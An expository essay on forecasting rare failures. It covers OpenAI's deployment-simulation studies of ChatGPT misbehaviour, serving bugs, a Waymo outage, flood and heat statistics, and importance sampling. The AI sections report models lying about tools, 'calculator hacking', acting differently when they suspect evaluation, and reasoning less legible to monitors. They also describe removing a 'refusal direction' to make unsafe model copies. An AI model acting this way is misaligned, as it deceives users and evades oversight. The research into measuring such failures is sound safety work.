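Held-out query sets come from the same source as the fitting sample, so they cannot show whether the test queries resemble what users will send, or whether the system will behave the same way in use as it did in testing. A developer can find out only by making a forecast, releasing the system and counting the failures that follow.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

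OpenAI has compared forecasts with deployed behaviour for several of its models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a method they call deployment simulation. They took conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted the replies that showed a given kind of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader counted that misbehaviour in the new model's real conversations.

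The method uses the rate observed in replayed replies as its forecast, without fitting a tail curve. If 20 of 100,000 replayed replies show a behaviour, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. Its successes are therefore not evidence that extrapolation works. The method does test an assumption behind every tail forecast, that the test cases and test software resemble those in deployment. If the differences are large enough to make a simple rate wrong by a factor of 20, a curve fitted to the same replies is also based on unrepresentative data.

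Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all reasoning versions. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, coding agents, conversations with attached files and requests sent by other companies' software.

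The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, covering 20 behaviours for each of three releases. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

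The correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

Predicting the direction of a change is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's existing evaluations, which use prompts that earlier models had answered badly. Among the behaviours both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Deployment simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the existing evaluations for 7 (54%). Three of the existing evaluations' six misses were ties on extremist content, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any prompt. Without that category, deployment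 simulation would have been right for 9 out of 10 and the existing evaluations for 7.

The forecasts did not do better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. They scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that simulation was better). Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation had the smaller error for 8 of 11 behaviours. Where it had changed less, simulation had the smaller error for only 3 of 9. Rates per 100,000 replies for some of the behaviours were:

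| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's actual rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Common cases dominate this score, as they do the average scores described earlier. Williams and colleagues used a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises a miss by a given factor more when the behaviour is more frequent. Relative to reusing the old rates, the penalty for forecasting fabricated facts 2.5 times too low was larger than the penalty for forecasting calculator hacking 21 times too low. If calculator hacking had occurred once in ten million replies and the forecast had missed by the same factor, its penalty would have been about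 3,500 times smaller.

### The largest miss

Calculator hacking is a form of cheating in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

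Sampling noise cannot explain an error that large. If the replay used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70 cases, but the forecast corresponds to about three. A larger replay would have made the forecast more precise without correcting the error.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of a behaviour when model $X$ replays conversations that users had with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ the actual rate after $X$ is released. Then

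$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the forecast divided by the actual rate. The first factor on the right measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures the effect of differences between the replay software and the production system. Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect copy of the production system, the largest remaining error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The replay software must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. They suspect the main cause was a difference in how the replay drew responses from the model, which they have since corrected.

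So the same model cheated at least eight times as often in production as in the replay, which continued conversations from its own deployment. A failure mechanism can evidently lie partly outside the model, in its tools or in the software that runs it. Testing the model in different software can make such a mechanism look rare or hide it altogether. The two factors can also cancel out, so a forecast looks accurate until one of them changes.

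Rates also changed while a model was in use. For the median behaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was updating system prompts and other settings during that time. They suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

### Failures too new or too rare for the replay

Replaying old conversations with a new model can reveal a failure that the old model never had. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 replay GPT-5 conversations and found calculator hacking when they automatically audited the replies, so the method would have caught it before release. They know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations with these models. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and an easy one because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned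 behaviour in the comparison.

After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind could be and still go undetected. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one at 5%, they allowed each kind a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an expected count of at least 20, or about 0.003% of the 700,000 conversations. This rate is about seven times the limit from the rule of three, which assumes that a single example is enough for detection.

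A misalignment just below the floor could still occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million conversations. This audit took place after release, and for forecasts made before release, OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one. They suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then adjusting the estimate to account for the oversampling.

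They concede that even this would not be enough if a new model has new affordances, meaning new things it can do or has access to. For example, a model that gains the ability to send email could email a private document to the wrong person. Old conversations with a model that had no email would rarely prompt the new model to send anything, so replaying more of them would hardly help.

### Public conversations and coding agents

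Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less often, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with actual rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11 of them. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat conversations as in deployment, even though those conversations were at least a year older than the model. But errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with tool use and longer tasks as for other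 behaviours. WildChat contains little such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

Coding agents are harder to replay, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could do real damage. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. To measure realism, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the same as guessing, once the imitating model could see the original run, a copy of the code, and records of past tool responses.

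OpenAI's newer models have been somewhat harder to simulate convincingly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which the judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% for the original runs, which came from a mix of models. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the forecast too low.

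Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, but neither received any at the highest severity. By the rule of three, zero flags in 54,218 tasks limits the highest-severity rate to about one in 18,000, provided the monitor would have caught every case. Catching every case may be getting harder, because the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's.

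Improving a simulation can also make it impossible to check old forecasts fairly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of only 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. But OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the actual rates, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

### Serving bugs that the evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the software that serves the models to users. The company's evaluations had not detected the decline.

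The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to those servers by mistake. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests.

A test of 1,000 separate requests sent through the same route would almost certainly have encountered this bug, since a misrouting rate of 0.8% would affect about eight of them. But a drop in a benchmark score would have been hard to see. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when requests are routed properly and 60% when they are misrouted. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then lower the average score by only 0.16 percentage points. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 490,000 questions to have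 an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 1,200 questions would be enough.

Misrouting rates also differed by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. A tester using Google's service would have needed at least 250,000 requests to expect one misrouted request, and a tester running the model on a separate test server might never have seen any. No test before 29 August, however large, could have measured the 16% rate, because the change that caused it had not yet happened.

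The second bug came from a wrong setting on one type of server. It occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. A larger benchmark could have contained such answers and still missed the problem because, as Anthropic explains, Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The testers needed a different measurement more than a larger sample, and Anthropic has since added a pre-deployment check for unexpected characters.

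The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chips. A shortcut for finding the most probable next words sometimes returned completely wrong results, only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. A workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024. Anthropic removed the workaround in late August 2025 because engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

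Testers could not have found the compiler bug by running more prompts at a batch size that did not trigger it. They would have had to vary the batch size, which they had no particular reason to suspect. Anthropic responded to the three bugs by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. The continuous evaluations would run under whatever settings apply to users' requests at the time, including settings that nobody thought to vary.

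### A power outage that overloaded remote assistance

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at intersections and added to the congestion. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

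Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that some signals were dark by noon but its cars had no notable problems for hours. Requests rose well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these were at dark signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

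A queue can fail this suddenly because waits stay short until requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. Suppose all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, so they could answer 140 a minute. If 126 requests a minute arrive at random times, the average wait is about one second. If demand rises 22%, to 154 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 14 a minute. After 20 minutes, 280 cars are waiting, and a new request takes two minutes to reach an assistant.

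More tests of single cars would not have shown this failure. A car that meets a dark traffic signal on an ordinary day gets a quick answer because hundreds of other cars aren't sending requests at the same time, and ten thousand such tests would give the same result. More small outages would not have helped either, because they would have added more short waiting times to the record, and a tail curve fitted to those times would have forecast short waits for a large outage too.

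One power failure caused all 7,000 crossings, and their requests went to the same group of assistants, so counting them as independent trials also overstates the sample size. The relevant cases for this mechanism are outages, and Waymo says the earlier ones were smaller. Deployment simulation has a similar gap. It replays each conversation separately, so it would miss a failure that occurs only when many users make requests at once.

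Waymo could have found the problem with a different kind of test, such as simulating several hundred cars requesting confirmation at once or comparing the likely number of requests with the number its staff could handle. Since the outage, it has added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Outsiders still cannot easily calculate how large an outage the system could withstand. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026.

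## Flood, rainfall and heat forecasts tested on longer records and simulations

Hydrologists can often tell from the preceding days' weather data whether rain, melting snow or a tropical cyclone caused a flood. They can then fit a separate curve to the floods from each mechanism and see how much the forecast changes. Most records cover only a few decades, so climate scientists also test tail curves on simulated weather covering thousands of years.

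### Floods with several causes

In the US Geological Survey study *Evaluation of mixed-population flood-frequency analysis*, Murphy (2001) separated floods into three populations: ordinary floods, floods from tropical cyclones, and floods released when ice jams broke up. A single frequency curve for all three fitted the data poorly. At Massachusetts gauging stations with little data, it underestimated the tropical-cyclone floods.

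A simple example shows how large such an error can be. Suppose a river has an average of five ordinary floods a year, with exponentially distributed peak flows averaging 100 cubic metres per second. Tropical cyclones also flood it once every 50 years on average, with peaks averaging 500 cubic metres per second. The $T$-year flood is the flow that the river exceeds with probability $1/T$ in any one year.

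| Flood | Ordinary floods only (m³/s) | Both mechanisms (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 386 | 395 |
| 100-year | 621 | 690 |
| 1,000-year | 852 | 1,498 |

A 50-year record has a 37% chance of containing no cyclone flood. A hydrologist using a record without one would estimate the 10-year flood almost exactly but put the 1,000-year flood at little more than half its true size.

Real rivers in the mountains of the western United States show a similar pattern. Floods there come from rain, from snowmelt, or from rain falling on snow. Hydrologists sorted the floods in 308 watersheds by cause, using records from 1980 to 2020 at the longest, and found at least two kinds in 281 of them. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to each kind and multiplied the results:

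$$F(x) = F_{\text{rain}}(x)\,F_{\text{snowmelt}}(x)\,F_{\text{rain on snow}}(x).$$

If the three kinds are independent, this product is the probability that none of them exceeds the flow $x$. Separating the kinds generally changed the estimated 10-year flood by less than 5%. But it raised the 200-year flood by at least 5% in 57% of the watersheds and lowered it by at least 5% in another 15%. On the Gallatin River in Montana, the estimated return period of a flow of 300 cubic metres per second fell from over 500 years to about 70 years.

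Fitting a separate curve to each kind of flood can lower the estimates. Mixing many small floods of one kind with a few large floods of another can make the combined sample more skewed than either kind alone, and a single curve fitted to that sample then has too heavy a tail. When the record contains floods from both mechanisms, ignoring one of them can make estimates too high or too low.

These figures measure how much the forecasts changed. A 40-year record is too short to test whether the new forecasts of the 200-year flood are right. The hydrologists also left out any kind of flood with fewer than 20 examples at a site, because they could not fit a reliable curve to so few. Their method could therefore miss a rare mechanism even if the record contained a dozen examples of it.

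German hydrologists included small floods to try to learn more about each mechanism. They found 11 river basins, out of 169, where a plot of flood size against rarity bends sharply upward. They used every separate rise in the river, typically about 800 per basin, rather than only the largest flow of each year. They sorted these rises into those caused by rain on dry ground and those caused by snowmelt or by rain on wet ground.

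On the Müglitz, one of the 11 rivers, rain on dry ground caused four of the six largest annual floods but hardly any of the smaller ones. On another river, the Este, the largest floods came from wet ground and snowmelt. In each basin, one kind of flood had a power-law tail and the other had a lighter one. For floods rarer than once in ten years, a curve that combined the two kinds had smaller errors than a standard extreme value fit, but it tended to overestimate smaller floods.

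Small events could help when a mechanism is missing from a river's record of extreme floods, because the same mechanism might have caused dozens of the river's ordinary rises. A hydrologist who knows what caused each rise could fit a curve to the ones that mechanism caused. However, the German results are weak evidence that this improves forecasts. The hydrologists chose the 11 basins because very large floods had already occurred there, chose the power laws after looking at plots of the data, and measured the errors on the same records used for the fit.

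Standard methods still often treat all floods as one population, according to *Flood Typing and Mixed Population Study* (2025).

### Fitting a mixture without knowing the causes

When nobody has recorded the cause of each flood, an analyst can still fit a curve with two components to the flood sizes alone. The hydrologist Fabio Rossi and two colleagues proposed such a curve in 1984, the two-component extreme value distribution. It gives the probability that a year's largest flood is at most $q$ as

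$$F(q) = \exp\left(-\lambda_1 e^{-q/\theta_1} - \lambda_2 e^{-q/\theta_2}\right).$$

Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the average numbers of floods per year from the two mechanisms, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are their average peak flows. The mechanism with the larger $\theta$ determines the far tail. The river in the example above follows this distribution exactly, with $\lambda_1=5$, $\theta_1=100$, $\lambda_2=0.02$ and $\theta_2=500$.

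In *Goodness-of-fit, identifiability and extrapolation*, Totaro, Kuczera and Iacobellis (2024) fitted this two-component curve to annual floods in 31 catchments in eastern Australia, with records of 70 to 101 years. They compared it with the method in Australia's national guidelines, which sets aside unusually small annual floods and fits a three-parameter curve to the rest. The two methods fitted the data about equally well overall, but the two-component curve gave 95% intervals for the 50-year and 100-year floods that were about half as wide.

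Totaro and colleagues leave open which intervals better represent the true uncertainty. The narrower ones depend on the strong assumption that both components have exponential tails, which fixes the shape parameter at zero. The national method instead estimates the skewness from the data and includes the uncertainty of that estimate in its intervals.

The narrower intervals seem too narrow in places. Some annual floods lay outside the two-component curve's 95% limits at 16 of the 31 sites, compared with six sites for the national method. This comparison favours wide intervals, because they contain more of the data whether or not the curve is right. Still, the three largest floods in 83 years on the Boorowa River were all well above the two-component curve's upper limit, so a forecaster relying on its limits there would have been overconfident about the largest floods.

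An analyst can estimate a component's parameters only if that component produced enough of the annual maxima. If one component produced nearly all of them, very different values of $\lambda$ and $\theta$ for the other fit the data equally well. In eastern Australia, the component with the larger floods produced most of the annual maxima at all but four sites, so its parameters were well determined even in records of about 20 years.

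Forecasters would most need a mixture when the component with the larger floods is rare. The example river has on average one cyclone flood in 50 years. If a record contains exactly one, and the hydrologist knows that a cyclone caused it, the 95% confidence interval for the average size of cyclone floods still runs from about a quarter of that flood's size to about 40 times its size. Rossi and colleagues had the same difficulty with Italian rivers, where a rare component produced the largest floods, and warned that estimates from a single river's record were very uncertain.

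Fitting a mixture does not help if the record contains no cyclone flood. Totaro and colleagues fitted the two-component curve to 100 simulated years from a river with a single flood mechanism. The fit assigned nearly all the annual maxima to the component with the larger floods, recovered parameters close to the true ones for that component, and left the other component undetermined. A record that missed every cyclone would give a similar result, with no sign that a heavier component existed.

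### Testing rainfall curves on simulated years

Climate models can supply much longer records. Each run from slightly different starting conditions gives a different but equally plausible history of the weather, and researchers can pool many runs into thousands of simulated years. That is enough to fit a forecast to a small share of the years and test it against the rarer events in the rest.

Ben Alaya, Zwiers and Zhang (2020), in *An evaluation of block-maximum-based estimation of very long return period precipitation extremes*, used 35 runs of a Canadian model covering North America from 1951 to 2000. This gave them 1,750 annual rainfall maxima for each grid cell, about 50 kilometres across. They fitted the generalized extreme value distribution to the 50 maxima from one run and to all 1,750, then compared the fitted curve's 1,000-year hourly rainfall with the value read directly from the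 1,750 simulated years.

The fits assume that the maxima are max-stable, meaning that the largest of several annual maxima follows the same family of curves with the same $\xi$. Estimates of $\xi$ from 1-year, 10-year and 20-year maxima should then agree, apart from noise. Across much of the simulated continent they differed by more than noise, and on average the estimate of $\xi$ fell as the maxima were taken over longer periods.

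The curves fitted to all 1,750 annual maxima gave roughly correct 100-year rainfall over much of the continent, but their 1,000-year rainfall was too low along much of the west coast and too high over most of the rest. The extrapolation ratio was 0.57, so these errors occurred within the range of the fitting sample. Ordinary annual maxima far outnumber extreme ones, so they mostly determine the fitted curve. Fitting the curves to ten-year maxima instead removed much of the error.

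An analyst with 50 years of observations would usually get no warning that the curve fits poorly. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the curve in 13.4% of grid cells when it used 50 maxima and in a large share of cells when it used all 1,750. If the curve were right everywhere, the expected rejection rate would be 5%.

Ben Alaya and colleagues suggest that the curves failed because different kinds of weather produce the extremes. At one location in the Pacific Northwest, the heaviest rainfall came from rare, very intense atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air from the ocean. A mixture fitted to that location's annual maxima assigned 17% of them to a component with a $\xi$ of 0.4 and the rest to one with a $\xi$ of −0.05. Under this mixture, the 1,000-year rainfall is nearly twice what the lighter-tailed component would produce alone. Ben Alaya and colleagues present the mixture only as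 a possible explanation and do not recommend it for extrapolation.

If the mixture is right, a 50-year record there would contain eight or nine maxima from the heavier component, but the single curve still gives too low a forecast. A single fitted curve can therefore be unsafe even when the data include an example of every known mechanism.

### Probable maximum precipitation

Engineers design dams and nuclear plants to withstand the probable maximum precipitation, traditionally defined as the greatest rainfall possible over an area in a given time. In 2024, the US National Academies proposed redefining it as an amount with an extremely low annual probability, which forecasters would estimate from very large sets of simulations.

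In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) simulated 10,560 years of weather for the contiguous United States with ACE2, a machine-learning model that imitates a climate model but needs much less computation. They then compared the 1,000-year and 10,000-year values estimated from several fitted curves with those taken directly from the simulated data.

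For rainfall, curves fitted to the annual maxima gave estimates that were far too high, especially in the wettest places. Generalized Pareto curves fitted to only the 499 wettest days in each grid cell agreed well with the simulated values. For temperature, fits to annual maxima worked well, as did threshold fits at every threshold tried.

With a high enough threshold, Paciorek and Cooley also got nearly the same rainfall estimates whether they fitted the four seasons separately or together. A very high threshold excludes the kinds of storm that never produce the heaviest rain, so analysts need not sort storms by type. This is a useful alternative to fitting a mixture, but it requires a very large sample. Their simulation had 499 days above the threshold in 10,560 years, or about one every 21 years, so a 50-year record would contain only two or three.

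The agreement also covers only part of what a dam designer might want to know. The 10,000-year check relies on little more than the single wettest day in each grid cell, although there are many cells. Paciorek and Cooley estimate rainfall for 100,000 and one million years too, but these periods are about 10 and 100 times the length of their simulation, so they have no simulated record long enough to check those estimates.

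### How long a record needs to be

Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, used a simulated planet covered entirely by water to test the effect of record length. Its climate is the same at every longitude and in both hemispheres, so they could pool data from many places into a record of 12,896 years for each latitude. They cut each record into pieces of 10, 30, 50 and 100 years and fitted a curve to the annual maxima in each piece.

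At a latitude of about 40 degrees, the 10-year pieces usually gave rainfall estimates that were too low. The middle half of the estimates of 1,000-year daily rainfall spanned 28.6 millimetres with 10-year pieces, 12.8 with 30-year pieces and 6.8 with 100-year pieces. Combining many 10-year pieces did not remove the bias, because each fit tended to be too low. With 30 to 50 years per piece, the median estimate was about right, but the estimate from any one piece could still be wrong by around 20%.

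Patel and Schneider's test measures something different from that of Ben Alaya and colleagues, who found large errors with 1,750 years, so the two sets of results need not conflict. Patel and Schneider took as their true values a curve fitted to all 12,896 years, so their test shows how far a short record departs from a long one when both are fitted with the same kind of curve. It leaves out the error from using the wrong curve, which was the main problem in the North American test. A planet without land also lacks the regional differences that help produce several kinds of storm in one place.

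Whether short records give estimates that are too low or too high depends on the tail of the distribution. When the true tail is bounded, a short record usually makes the estimated bound too low, because it seldom contains values near the limit. In places with heavy-tailed rainfall, the estimates can be too high. Patel and Schneider repeated the test on a 500-year run of a more realistic climate model, in which temperature had a bounded tail almost everywhere. Estimates of the 100-year temperature from short records were too low by as much as 1.5 °C.

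### Mechanisms missing from the simulation

A simulation can test a curve only against mechanisms it can produce. Ben Alaya and colleagues used a model that does not represent individual convective storms, such as thunderstorms. Its large-scale weather came from a global model too coarse to simulate tropical cyclones, so the team expects few or none in its results. Tropical cyclones caused the floods that Murphy found underestimated in Massachusetts, so even 1,750 simulated years would provide little evidence about that error.

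ACE2 was trained on about 65 years of reconstructed weather. In longer simulations, it produced heavier rainfall than any in that record, but this does not show that it would produce a type of storm absent from the record. Paciorek and Cooley did not investigate in depth whether ACE2's extremes are realistic, and they note that checking the most extreme ones is difficult or impossible by definition.

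Running such a model for longer makes the estimates more precise but does not add the missing mechanisms, which would have to come from another source, such as a different climate model.

### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the northwestern United States and western Canada broke temperature records by large margins and caused hundreds of deaths. At many weather stations, the temperature exceeded the upper bound of curves fitted to earlier summers, so the forecasts had in effect assigned the event zero probability.

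Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, asked whether better statistics could have avoided this. They fitted four statistical models to the highest temperature of each summer from 1950 to 2020 at 438 American stations. They then counted the stations where the 2021 temperature was above each model's median estimate of the upper bound.

| Statistical model | Stations above the bound in 2021 |
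|---|---|
| Each station separately, with a greenhouse-gas trend | Over 38% |
| The same, plus drought, El Niño and urbanization | Over 28% |
| The same, with curves that vary smoothly across the region | 10.3% |
| The same, also allowing for one heatwave affecting many stations | 3.4% |

The share for the last model was 9.4% without the information on urbanization. With that information, the 2021 temperature was still above the median bound at about 15 stations, but the 95% intervals for the bound included the 2021 temperature at every station.

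The largest relative improvements came from using information from neighbouring stations. None of these changes adds a new kind of heatwave to the data, so much of the apparent impossibility must have come from estimating each station's bound separately from about 70 summers or fewer. The bias that Patel and Schneider found in short temperature records supports this explanation, but most of that bias disappears with longer records, so it probably explains only part of the error in records of this length.

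The percentages also overstate the improvement. At many coastal stations, the last two models estimated bounds that were finite but very high. No heatwave would exceed a high enough bound, so staying below it does not show that the model gave this heatwave a realistic probability. Zhang and colleagues also designed their models after the heatwave, to make it easier to explain. All 438 stations experienced the same event, so the results are closer to one test than to 438 independent tests.

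Some evidence points to a new mechanism. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that including the 2021 temperatures made the fitted curve fail a goodness-of-fit test at many stations where it had passed before, and who concluded that those temperatures came from a different distribution. The heat also had an unusual physical cause. Several days earlier, moisture condensing in an atmospheric river over the Pacific had warmed the air, which warmed further as it sank over the region. But the failed tests show only that the temperatures were unlikely under the fitted curve, and a badly estimated curve would produce the same result.

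Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *Extremes on Rewind*, describe the 2021 heatwave as a combination of familiar causes. A strong area of high pressure brought clear skies near the longest day of the year, along with sinking air and winds that kept cool ocean air away. Earlier heatwaves had similar causes, but in 2021 several of these causes were exceptionally strong at once, and no other modern heatwave closely resembles it. Weather services predicted the extreme temperatures several days ahead, so known physics was enough to produce them once the starting conditions were in place.

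The combination was still extremely rare. Zhang and colleagues cite a search of a large set of climate simulations, in which comparable departures from normal temperatures occurred about once in 100,000 years at a given place. Such an event is less surprising because a heatwave anywhere in the world would have attracted attention. If there were 100 independent regions, one would have an event this rare about every 1,000 years. Even that is rare enough to suggest that the simulations may underestimate how often these conditions coincide.

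Simulations can also reach the observed temperature through a different process from the real one. Lin and colleagues used an AI weather model to generate 1,000 possible histories of the 66 hours leading up to the conditions observed on 28 June. The region actually warmed rapidly over those hours, but all 1,000 simulated histories started too warm, by up to 5.8 °C, and then stayed at roughly the same temperature. A large collection of heatwaves from this model might therefore include temperatures like those of 2021 but not the process that produced them.

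The evidence points more to an extreme combination of familiar causes than to a wholly new mechanism, and fitting each station separately made the event look even less likely than it was. But an unprecedented combination can affect a forecast in much the same way as a mechanism absent from the record. A station's record could include summers with strong high pressure, summers with dry soil and summers with unusually warm air from the Pacific, but no summer with all three.

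## Searching for rare failures and estimating them from a model's internals

A developer can change a language model or its inputs so that rare failures become common, count them, and correct for the change. Nobody can do this with real heatwaves. Another approach is to calculate the failure rate from the numbers inside the model. Both approaches are meant to replace part of the fitted curve with evidence about the rare failures themselves.

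### Importance sampling

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a system produces the outcome $y$, and let $\Phi(y)$ be 1 if $y$ is a failure and 0 if it is not. The probability of failure is

$$\mu=\sum_y p(y)\,\Phi(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\Phi(y).$$

The second form holds for any distribution $q$ that gives some probability to every failure the system can produce. A tester can therefore draw $N$ outcomes from $q$, known as the proposal, and calculate

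$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i).$$

If the proposal makes a failure 1,000 times as likely as it was, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

In the worked example with two mechanisms, a fraction $10^{-s}$ of ordinary cases score above $s$. If any score above 7 counts as a failure, one ordinary case in ten million fails. If the tester draws instead from a stretched distribution in which a fraction $10^{-s/7}$ score above $s$, a tenth of the draws fail. The tester then weights each failure by $7\cdot 10^{-6s/7}$, so a draw that scores 7.5 counts as 0.0000026 of a failure. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about 6% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.7 billion draws to be as precise.

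Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of proposal draws that fail. The quantity $\chi^2$ is zero if the proposal makes every failure more likely by the same factor, and grows as the factors become more uneven. In the example, the first term is 9 and the second is about 28. A proposal that fails on every draw can still give a poor estimate if it nearly always fails in the same way.

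### Unsafe copies of a model

For a language model, the outcome is a whole response, which the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Angell and colleagues used an unsafe version of the model under test as the proposal. To make it, they calculated the difference between the model's average activations, the numbers it computes internally, on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. This gave them a "refusal direction", which they partly removed as the model responded. To keep the altered model close to the original, they blended the two models' probabilities at each token and switched back to the original after a set number of tokens. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the benchmark's requests.

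Across five models and 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 altered responses generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and about 500 samples to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and its advantage was larger where those were rarer.

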